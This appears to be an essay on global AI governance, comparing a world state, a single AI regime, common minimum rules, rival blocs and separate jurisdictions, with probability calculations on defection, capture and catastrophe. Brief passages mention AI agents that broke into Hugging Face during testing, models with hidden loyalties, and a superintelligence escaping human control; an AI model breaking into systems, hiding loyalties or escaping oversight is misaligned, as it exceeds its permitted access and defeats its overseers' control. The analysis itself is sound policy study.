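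An arms race could also spread tyranny from one country to another. If one country gained an advantage by replacing its soldiers with obedient machines, its rivals might feel obliged to copy it, and each would end up with an army unable to refuse an illegal order. Exports of surveillance tools could have a similar effect. George Orwell imagined the result in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world and fight endlessly. Caplan thinks totalitarianism would be more stable in such a world than it was in the twentieth century, because officials who looked abroad would see only the same misery. In his view, the greater danger to the three regimes would be more countries, because a new one might liberalise and make the others look bad.

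Suppose that each tyranny has a 1 per cent chance of liberalising each year, independently of the others. A single world tyranny would last 100 years on average. With three tyrannies, the first would liberalise after about 34 years on average, and with 190, after about 14 months. But if AI cut the yearly chance to one in a million, the first of 190 tyrannies would take more than 5,000 years on average to liberalise. Having many countries would therefore give little protection if AI secured every ruler in the same way.

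### If one project outgrows every rival

Nick Bostrom put a different objection to Caplan. A country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest, so a democratic world government could protect better against a totalitarian one than a divided world could. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard for one country to keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports him. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb four years after the first American test, and the United States had not used its lead to take over the world. But unlike an atomic bomb, AI may be able to improve itself.

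Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the board of the first project to build AGI could become a world government, even if nobody had planned one. The project would probably design the AGI to follow its board's instructions. If the AGI then improved itself fast enough, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system.

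The outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose that every project's power doubles in the same fixed time, D, and that the leader is ahead of its rivals by a time L. The leader is then

2^(L/D)

times as strong as any one rival. If rivals can simply add their strength together, this is also the number of them needed to match the leader. With a lead of six months, it gives:

| Time for power to double | Leader's strength compared with one rival |
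|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If power doubled every year, two rivals together would be stronger than the leader. If it doubled every month, matching the leader would take 64 rival projects, and there are far fewer than that at the frontier of AI. The formula leaves out sabotage by the leader and theft of its work by rivals. Monthly doubling is also unlikely to last long, because chips, power stations and factories take time to build, even if AI designs them.

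Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over by force. A government project would not have that check, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless the government shared its AI with them. Even so, the paper prefers a government project to a private one, because company boards are not designed to exercise political power and a chief executive with AGI might stop obeying them. The government would also probably step in eventually, in a hurry and without involving its allies.

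The paper favours a temporary coalition of democracies whose members would agree in advance to renegotiate its rules. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, larger for larger countries. One vote per person would let a country gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, and one vote per country would give each of about a hundred small states at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

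The note gives several reasons for not including every country. The United States would be unlikely to give up so much power, and might go ahead alone if others insisted on including everyone. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while extending it to all eight billion increases that number less than a hundredfold. But the billions of people left out would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce.

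Forethought describes these views as weakly held and the note as work in progress. It argues only that the risk of an accidental world government makes such a coalition more attractive, and leaves open whether the coalition would be best overall.

The note acknowledges that a coalition including the main chip-making countries would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. Its members would have to restrain one another, and Britain's loss of its veto over the atomic bomb suggests that the member with the equipment could easily push the others aside. The note's precedent for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, which replaced its interim rules in the early 1970s. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes, but Intelsat had never given it the power to disarm the other members.

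### One project or several

The number of AI projects is a separate question from the number of governments, since several countries could each have one project, or one country could have many. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call merging the West's leading AI projects "probably net bad" because it would concentrate so much power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

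The two main arguments for merging are that Western companies would no longer be racing one another, so they could spend more time on safety, and that a single project with government help might better protect its models from theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave similar reasons in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for expecting and preferring a project led by the US government. He thought no start-up could keep such a technology secure or should have sole control of it.

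Hadshar and Davidson doubt both benefits. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and rivals sometimes compete to be safer or expose one another's failings. Pooling all the West's computing power might lengthen its lead over China and give it time to be careful, but China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would have fewer places to defend, but each would be a more valuable target.

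The danger from concentrated power seems clearer to Hadshar and Davidson. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, and no competitors would push the project to share its best AI. Its founders could limit its powers and let other companies sell access to its models, but its leaders could reverse those policies more easily than they could get rid of real competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits. They recommend working on safeguards that would help with either one project or several.

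Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, writes in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, that "no one entity should be in charge", whether a government, a safety-minded company or an AI with good values. He doubts that people who centralise power in an emergency will give it up afterwards, and compares them to revolutionaries whose violence leads to a new dictatorship. He also notes that American officials used real threats, from Soviet spies to terrorists, to justify restrictions on freedom that many people later regretted.

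Barak accepts that some AI risks are real and that the technology is becoming concentrated in fewer hands, because more capable systems need more chips, electricity and data, which few organisations can afford. He believes laws and institutions can still spread access to AI, but does not explain which ones would be strong enough. His examples of governments that exaggerated a danger or reacted too harshly are less helpful if the danger is a weapon that a single careless project could release.

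Some who expect many competing AI powers also think that, if no single system dominates, developers can learn from early mistakes when building later models, and well-behaved systems can join forces against a dangerous one, much as police and citizens contain criminals. A single all-powerful system, they think, would have to be right the first time. But competition might favour AI that spends its resources on growth and influence over AI that spends some on helping people. The comparison with policing holds only if defence is about as easy as attack. If one system could design a disease that spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, a thousand trustworthy systems might be too late to stop it.

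## Defection: the danger that one jurisdiction breaks the common rules

A disease of that kind would harm every country, even if only one country let somebody make it. This is a weakest-link risk, which harms everyone if any one jurisdiction fails to prevent it. Governments can agree on restrictions to manage such risks, but each then depends on the others to keep them. Defection is a jurisdiction's refusal or failure to keep a restriction that others rely on. A government may defect because it wants an advantage over its rivals, thinks the restriction is foolish, or lacks the inspectors to enforce it.

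### When one failure is enough

Landau's case for redundancy relied on one sound unit making up for the others. For a weakest-link risk, the calculation is reversed. If each of n jurisdictions independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of five jurisdictions independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single regime. The chance that all five fail is about one in three thousand. Having several jurisdictions therefore reduces the risk when harm requires all of them to fail, but increases it when one failure is enough.

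For the five jurisdictions together to be as safe as the single regime, each would need a failure risk of 4.4 per cent instead of 20. With 190 jurisdictions, each would need a risk of about 0.12 per cent.

Governments are not equally reliable, and the least reliable ones matter most to the overall risk. Suppose four countries each have a 1 per cent risk of failure and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk. The chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent. Halving the risk in all four safer countries would reduce that chance only to about 22 per cent, while halving it in the fifth alone would reduce it to 14 per cent. Careful governments therefore have a selfish reason to pay for inspectors and secure laboratories in other countries.

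Shared causes of failure make backups much less useful, but they also reduce the risk that at least one government fails. If a quarter of each government's risk came from one cause that struck them all, the chance of at least one failure among the five would fall from 67 to about 58 per cent. If they always failed together, it would be 20 per cent.

The comparison probably makes the single regime look safer than it would be. A world authority would still have to enforce its rules in every province, and a corrupt provincial police chief could protect a forbidden laboratory as easily as a corrupt president could. The authority could dismiss the police chief or send its own officers, which governments ordinarily cannot do in one another's territory. Nobody knows whether this advantage would make the whole world as safe as one well-run country.

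### Best performer, total effort and weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts combine into a public good, which is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the efforts simply add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the largest effort counts, and sometimes only the smallest. If five governments make efforts of 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the results are:

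| What counts | Result | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The best performer | 9 | Finding a reliable test for hidden loyalties in AI models, which every country can use once one has published it |
| The total | 25 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions from data centres |
| The weakest link | 1 | Keeping thieves from copying a dangerous model that several countries hold |

A country that sets up its own advanced AI project may make the world safer by adding another attempt to find the test, but less safe by adding another place from which a thief could steal the model.

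Hirshleifer showed that weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. A country that wants a test for hidden loyalties can wait for somebody else to find one, but a country that neglects its part of a weakest-link good brings the result down to its own level and so loses the benefit too. He thought this helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with volunteers who contributed in turn. As predicted, people free rode least when the smallest contribution determined the result and most when the largest did.

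This is encouraging only if every government wants the protection enough to pay for its share. A government that cares little about the danger, or is too poor to guard against it, sets the level of protection for everybody.

The number of participants matters too. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments with a game in which everyone earned the most if all players chose the highest effort, but a player who chose it lost money if anyone else chose a low effort. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached the highest effort. In groups of 14 to 16, most players had dropped to the lowest within ten rounds. Unlike governments, the players could not talk to one another, but the result suggests that two powers would trust an agreement on AI more easily than fifteen would.

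### When the most optimistic government decides

A government can also break a common restriction because it believes this will benefit the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of twenty countries can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen think it would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the most optimistic government decides for all of them.

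Suppose five governments are each considering whether to publish the complete files of a powerful AI model. Publication would do harm, with a value of −1, but each government has to estimate this value, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. The average is −0.96, which is almost exactly right, but the fifth government still publishes the files because its own estimate is positive.

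Bostrom and his co-authors model each estimate as the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each government has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the action would do good. The chance that at least one acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 50 per cent with four governments, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

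Five governments that agreed to follow a majority vote would make the mistake only 3 per cent of the time. Governments could also reduce the danger without consulting one another. A government's decision to go ahead matters only if all the others have held back, and their restraint is evidence that its own estimate of the benefit is too high. In one version of the model, each of four governments should act only if it estimates that the benefit is at least as large as a typical error.

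Obeying national law does not solve the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) explains that a scientist who defers to the law at home leaves the decision to a government, and the government that has the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to allow it.

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group must consent, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If five governments each had a veto over a useful safety rule with a true value of +1, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one would mistakenly block it. Requiring unanimity would therefore protect the world from one country's rash action, but it would also make useful measures harder to adopt.

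Bostrom and his co-authors admitted in 2013 that history may not favour their advice to conform, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them, including Galileo. They suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that strong pressure to conform may once have held back too many good ideas, or that humanity may have been lucky. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases a reply on their concession.

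The danger of breaking a common rule depends partly on whether other people can correct the mistake. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have shown it, and little would have been lost. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants ruined huge areas of farmland, and nobody could take them back. Publishing an AI model's files is similar, because nobody can recall the copies.

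### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been that easy to make, a government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would soon have made the same discovery. Eventually some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky, because nobody knew before the 1930s that bombs would be hard to make.

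His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

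- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups in their territory from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies:

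| Type | His example | Who does the damage | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Individuals or small groups | Intensive policing in every country, and global governance if some countries refuse to do it |
| 2a | A weapon that lets whoever strikes first win safely | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
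| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful people who misjudge the risk | More caution, by the first to try and by everyone after them |

A race to build highly capable AI could be a type 2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to a less careful rival. Better domestic policing would not help if governments themselves wanted to race. Bostrom thinks it might make matters worse, because states with strong control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars.

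Type 1 is the most difficult case for anyone who values separate jurisdictions. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to leave its citizens unwatched. He compares a country that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. To show how far surveillance might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device round the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Yet a country that refused to spy on its people, and so left the rest of the world exposed to such a pandemic, could also be the best refuge from tyranny.

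Bostrom offers only one reason in favour of all this, although people often read him as recommending it. That reason is no stronger than the probability that his hypothesis is true, which he regards as an open question. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it largely unused, since a government might have only days to respond to a new danger. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests that using the system should require permission from several independent parties.

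Bostrom's argument supports a global power strong enough to prevent wars between great powers, arms races and the reckless use of a few technologies, but that power need not control taxes, schools or trade. But he acknowledges that one dominant superpower could meet this need by imposing its will in an emergency. His argument therefore offers no protection against the concentration of power that Caplan and Forethought fear.

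### Whether more powerful states would reduce the danger

Some critics reply that states are a main source of catastrophe, and that giving one of them control over everybody would increase the danger. A world government would need advanced weapons and a vast AI surveillance system to stay in power. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone broke away. It might also hold back harmless research that threatened its position. Governments also often fail to use the power they already have for the common good. Many subsidise fossil fuels and farming despite the environmental damage, because the beneficiaries are well organised.

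By Caplan's figures, the three totalitarian regimes he discussed killed about 110 million civilians. All three existed in a world of many states, so their record does not show that a single state would be worse. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's people, would now be about 1.2 billion deaths.

The critics are on firmer ground when they distinguish the power to prevent a disaster from the will to use it. Let v be the chance that a vulnerability arises that would otherwise devastate civilisation, s the chance that a world authority would stop it, and t the chance that the authority would become a lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority reduces the overall danger only if

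v × s > t.

If t were 25 per cent, as Caplan guessed for a world government, a perfectly effective authority would be worth the risk only if v exceeded 25 per cent, and an authority that worked half the time only if v exceeded 50 per cent. If the vulnerability threatened extinction, a much smaller v could justify the authority. t would probably also be much lower for an authority confined to a few technologies than for a full world government, which makes Bostrom's narrower version easier to defend.

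The critics also reply that free research produces remedies as well as dangers. Vaccines or good masks could protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance, and more independent researchers would be more likely to invent these protections in time. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so the weapon might well come into use first even if researchers discovered both on the same day.

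### Spreading out the defences

One way to limit defection is to restrict who can have powerful AI, through export controls, licences or a ban on publishing model files. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose this approach, which they call nonproliferation, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that if only a few companies supply AI to everyone, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as computer worms of the 2000s spread through Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers also have the access they need to find the flaw. If somebody leaks a model despite the restrictions, a society that relied on them may have no other defence ready.

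Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put many separate defences where attacks would do their damage. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend using AI to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals and power grids. They also propose screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking dangerous supplies to guard against biological attacks. They note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has been costly but partly feasible because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and they see no such physical bottleneck for AI.

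A single restriction that stops 90 per cent of attacks lets 10 per cent through. Four defences that each stop only 60 per cent would together let through 0.4^4, or about 2.6 per cent. As with backup governments, the advantage depends on the defences failing independently.

Some of these defences would still depend on the countries with the weakest rules. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if hospitals abroad do nothing, but an attacker who cannot buy genetic material from a careful supplier may try one in a country that does not require screening. Spreading out the defences therefore reduces the need for common rules but does not remove it.

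Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals, including open models and several competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice suits competing regulators better than open models, since nobody can withdraw published files. They also regard the danger of AI escaping human control as speculative, partly because a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so caution about deployment would not have protected Hugging Face.

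### How many jurisdictions could defect

In his Cato Institute essay, Somin responds to the weakest-link argument that cooperation among a few major powers can be enough to deal with global problems. Whether this is true of AI depends on how many countries could cause the harm. If each of these countries had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the yearly risk would be about 2 per cent with two countries, nearly 10 per cent with ten, and 39 per cent with fifty.

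Few countries can now build the most advanced systems, and the United States is trying to limit China's access to the chips these systems require. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on.

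The rule could have a noticeable effect. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. This partly supports Somin, since one government that controls an essential supply can restrain companies in many countries without a world government. But the rule does not restrain the United States, which could also build something reckless. And American officials could relax the rule whenever they liked, so anyone relying on it would depend on a single authority.

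Falling costs will make such controls less effective. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $10 million of computing today would cost about $770,000 in a year, $59,000 in two years and $4,600 in three.

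Suppose that a control makes computing f times as expensive for a laboratory, and that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The control then delays the laboratory's access to that capability by

log f ÷ log g

years. With g = 13, making computing ten times as expensive buys about 11 months. Epoch AI's figure is for using AI, however, and the cost of training a new model may fall more slowly. If it fell threefold a year, the same control would buy about two years. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions on AI can buy a few months at most, because publicly available models follow so closely behind the best private ones. They add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could overwhelm a society that had relied on restrictions alone.

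How much falling costs matter depends on the danger. If a model above some fixed level of ability could help a beginner make a pandemic virus, then each year more countries would be able to build or run such a model. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might cover nearly every possible defector at first, but only a small fraction of them a few years later. If the danger is that one country will overpower the rest, falling costs matter less because they also help the leader. A few great powers might remain the only countries able to attempt it, so Somin's solution could last much longer.

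## Which risks each arrangement guards against

The best arrangement depends on the danger. For example, a pact between two great powers might prevent a bid for world domination but not a pandemic caused by a homemade pathogen. The table compares the five arrangements on seven risks. "Helps" means an arrangement would probably make the risk smaller than most of the other four would, and "harms" means it would make the risk larger. A question mark means there are good arguments on both sides.

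| Risk | World state | Single AI regime | Common minimum rules | A few large blocs | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken rule | Harms | Harms | Helps? | No clear difference | Helps? |
| Capture | Harms | Harms? | Helps? | No clear difference | Helps? |
| Worldwide tyranny | Harms | Harms? | Helps? | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Local tyranny | Helps? | No clear difference | No clear difference | Harms? | No clear difference |
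| Misuse of dangerous technology | Helps | Helps | Helps? | No clear difference | Harms |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Helps? | Helps? | Helps? | Harms | Harms? |
| Arms races and war | Helps? | Helps? | Helps? | Harms? | Harms |

Common minimum rules would cover only a few matters, which would limit the mistakes that could spread everywhere, but mistakes on those matters could do the most damage. Countries without common rules can compare results and drop what fails, but they may not do so, as the Basel rules and their imitators show. With three blocs, each would have only two others to learn from.

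Companies would find it harder to capture a single AI regime than a world state if nearly two hundred governments were watching for favouritism. Lobbyists have less to gain from a short list of rules, but they could still keep a necessary rule off it. Separate governments are harder for all but the richest companies to capture, though a company can also put pressure on a government by threatening to move. A bloc might favour its own leading company, but most of the damage would stay inside the bloc.

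Having no common rules does not clearly protect against worldwide tyranny. There would be no world authority to capture, but nothing would stop one country's AI project from outgrowing all the others. A single AI regime could stop that project, but whoever captured the regime would control the world's computing. Common minimum rules could forbid such a project without giving anyone an army, if governments obeyed them. Rivalry between blocs might delay domination by only a few decades, as it twice did in China.

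A world state could rescue people from a local tyrant. In 1957, for example, President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a white school. A worse central government might have sided with the governor. Leaders of blocs often protect friendly dictators, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary, though the European Union has pushed countries that want to join it to become more democratic. Without common rules, outsiders can do little about a tyrant, but his victims may have somewhere to flee. Common rules that cover only AI could limit the sale of surveillance tools, but they could also give a tyrant an excuse to monitor scientists.

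Common rules against misuse are only as good as the policing in the country that enforces them worst. A bloc's leader could police its own members but not the laboratories of a rival bloc.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. A central authority could end the race that tempts developers to skip safety tests. But if it approved one flawed design for everyone, there would be no differently built system to help contain the damage. Competing developers might provide one, though each new project is also another chance to lose control. Three rival blocs would face most of the same pressure to race but would produce few independent designs.

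A world state would end wars between states but not civil wars, and the American Civil War killed at least 600,000 soldiers. Enforcing a ban on AI projects could also start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The paper responds that if leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence is to everyone, fear of restarting it might be enough to enforce a ban. That fear might restrain governments that agree about the danger, but not one that thinks the others are exaggerating it. Rivalry between blocs gets a question mark because the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race for four decades without fighting each other directly.

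Common minimum rules come out best in the table partly because the table assumes that governments obey them. If nobody enforces the rules, there are in effect no common rules. Powerful inspectors could enforce them, but the arrangement would then start to resemble a single AI regime. This is why every favourable mark in that column has a question mark.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a single regime prevents every AI catastrophe but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a capture that nobody can reverse. Suppose that without it, fifty jurisdictions would each have a 0.02 per cent chance each year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. Over a century the single regime's risk reaches about 63 per cent, as with Somin's world government. For the fifty jurisdictions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the same:

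1 − 0.9998^(50 × 100) ≈ 63 per cent.

In general, if c is the regime's yearly risk of capture, d is each jurisdiction's yearly risk and n is the number of jurisdictions, the two are about equally dangerous when

c = n × d.

Small changes in the assumptions upset this balance:

| Assumption | Single regime | Separate jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 63% | 63% |
| Only five jurisdictions can cause a catastrophe | 63% | 10% |
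| The number able to do so rises steadily from five to fifty | 63% | 42% |
| Outsiders or citizens reverse half of all captures | 39% | 63% |
| The regime prevents only 80 per cent of catastrophes | 70% | 63% |
| Only five are capable, but each also has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of conquering the rest | 63% | 45% |

The starting case allows for separate countries causing a catastrophe but omits the risk that one of them overpowers the others and establishes a worldwide tyranny. The last row includes that risk, which removes much of the advantage of having only five capable countries.

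The figures also give every disaster equal weight. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny could harm every later generation. If the catastrophe were counted as a tenth as bad as the tyranny, the single regime would be the better choice only if its yearly risk of capture were below about 0.1 per cent. A threat of extinction would strengthen the case for the single regime.

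Nobody can now measure most of these inputs. No world regime has existed, so there is no record of how often one is captured. If five countries have built advanced AI for five years without a worldwide catastrophe, that is only 25 country-years of experience, and such a record would not be very surprising even if each country's yearly risk were as high as 11 per cent. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk was no more than 0.02 per cent, researchers would need about 15,000 country-years without a catastrophe, or three centuries of experience from fifty countries.

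Some inputs are easier to estimate. Governments could stage mock violations to learn how many secret projects inspectors would find. Analysts can count the countries that have enough chips and expertise today, though not how many will have them in ten years. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to the Prime Minister that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain" (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). How far it goes affects how many countries could catch up with the leader and how much warning they would have. No measurement can settle how bad a permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction, because that is a moral question.

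### What to centralise

Even without reliable numbers, the calculation suggests that governments should adopt a common rule when a failure anywhere would irreversibly harm everyone. They should make their own rules when the harm would be local or reversible, or when people do not yet know which rule works best.

The case for a common rule depends on the harm being both irreversible and able to spread across borders. In what Hirshleifer called the weakest-link case, where everyone's safety depends on the weakest effort, each jurisdiction capable of causing the harm adds to everyone's risk. But if the harm is reversible, governments can tighten their rules after the first failure without creating an authority that might become impossible to remove. If the harm stays local, other countries lose little and may learn from the failure.

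| | Harm stays in one jurisdiction | One failure harms everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People can repair it | Separate rules, as for AI that marks school exams | Shared warnings and voluntary standards, as for a faulty update to widely used software |
| Nobody can repair it | Separate rules and advice from abroad, as for an AI-controlled dam above a town | A binding common rule, as for making a pandemic virus |

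Governments have reason to try different rules when they are unsure which works best. But if they don't know whether a failure would be catastrophic, all of them have reason to be cautious, because a trial to find out could cause the catastrophe.

A common rule must also prevent more danger than its enforcers create. In the terms of the break-even calculation, an authority that prevents a share s of catastrophes does so only if

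c < s × n × d.

If each capable jurisdiction has a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.02 per cent and an authority prevents 80 per cent of catastrophes, the authority reduces the total risk only if its yearly risk of capture, c, is low enough. With fifty capable jurisdictions c must be below 0.8 per cent, and with five it must be below 0.08 per cent. An authority with a yearly capture risk of 0.1 per cent would therefore cut the risk over a century from 63 to 26 per cent with fifty jurisdictions, but raise it slightly, from about 10 to 11 per cent, with five. However, if governments wait until fifty countries are capable, the authority might be unable to find all the dangerous projects.

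Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons easily passes the test, because one country's malfunction could start a nuclear war and the rule would not require surveillance of ordinary citizens. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that humans alone must make launch decisions. Chesterman notes that the idea appears to be gaining support. Compliance would be hard to check, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners read its command software.

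Publishing a powerful model's files is harder to classify. Nobody can recall the copies, so one country's decision affects everyone permanently. But published files let a small country run AI that no foreign company or government can switch off. A common rule could forbid publication only above an agreed level of danger, such as the ability to help a beginner make a pandemic virus. Governments would have to agree on how to test for that ability.

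### A worldwide limit on training

A limit on how large an AI system anyone may train is the hardest case for the matching rule. If one country failed to enforce the limit, a superintelligent AI could escape human control and permanently harm everyone. But the inspections needed to prevent this could create an authority that nobody could remove.

MIRI, an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a full draft of such a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

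| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine |

Several 2025 models had already exceeded the upper limit. To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

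Limiting computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability about threefold each year. To give the same protection, the allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms too. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

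Inspecting AI chips is harder than inspecting uranium. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and power stations, so inspectors can watch it without watching everyone who uses electricity. Because AI chips are used for science, business and entertainment as well as dangerous projects, inspectors must learn what people are doing with them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse this system, but argue that the current path is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is a good answer if the only alternative is an unrestricted race, but it does not show that a looser agreement would be worse than theirs. They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. If a treaty would halve that chance, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the treaty is worth having only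 if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny.

The proposal has become more intrusive with time. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once it could, they wrote, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. The AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026 reports evidence that companies' use of AI is already speeding up AI development. Even a perfect limit on new training might therefore no longer be enough.

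### Dividing the authority's powers

The matching rule leaves open who should enforce a common rule, and governments could divide that job. Under MIRI's draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval before developers train a model in the monitored range. If the inspectors make mistakes independently and each misses 20 per cent of forbidden projects, together they miss only 4 per cent. But if each also wrongly stops 10 per cent of harmless projects, together they stop 19 per cent. Getting a secret project approved would require corrupting both inspectors, but either government could block another country's harmless project for selfish reasons.

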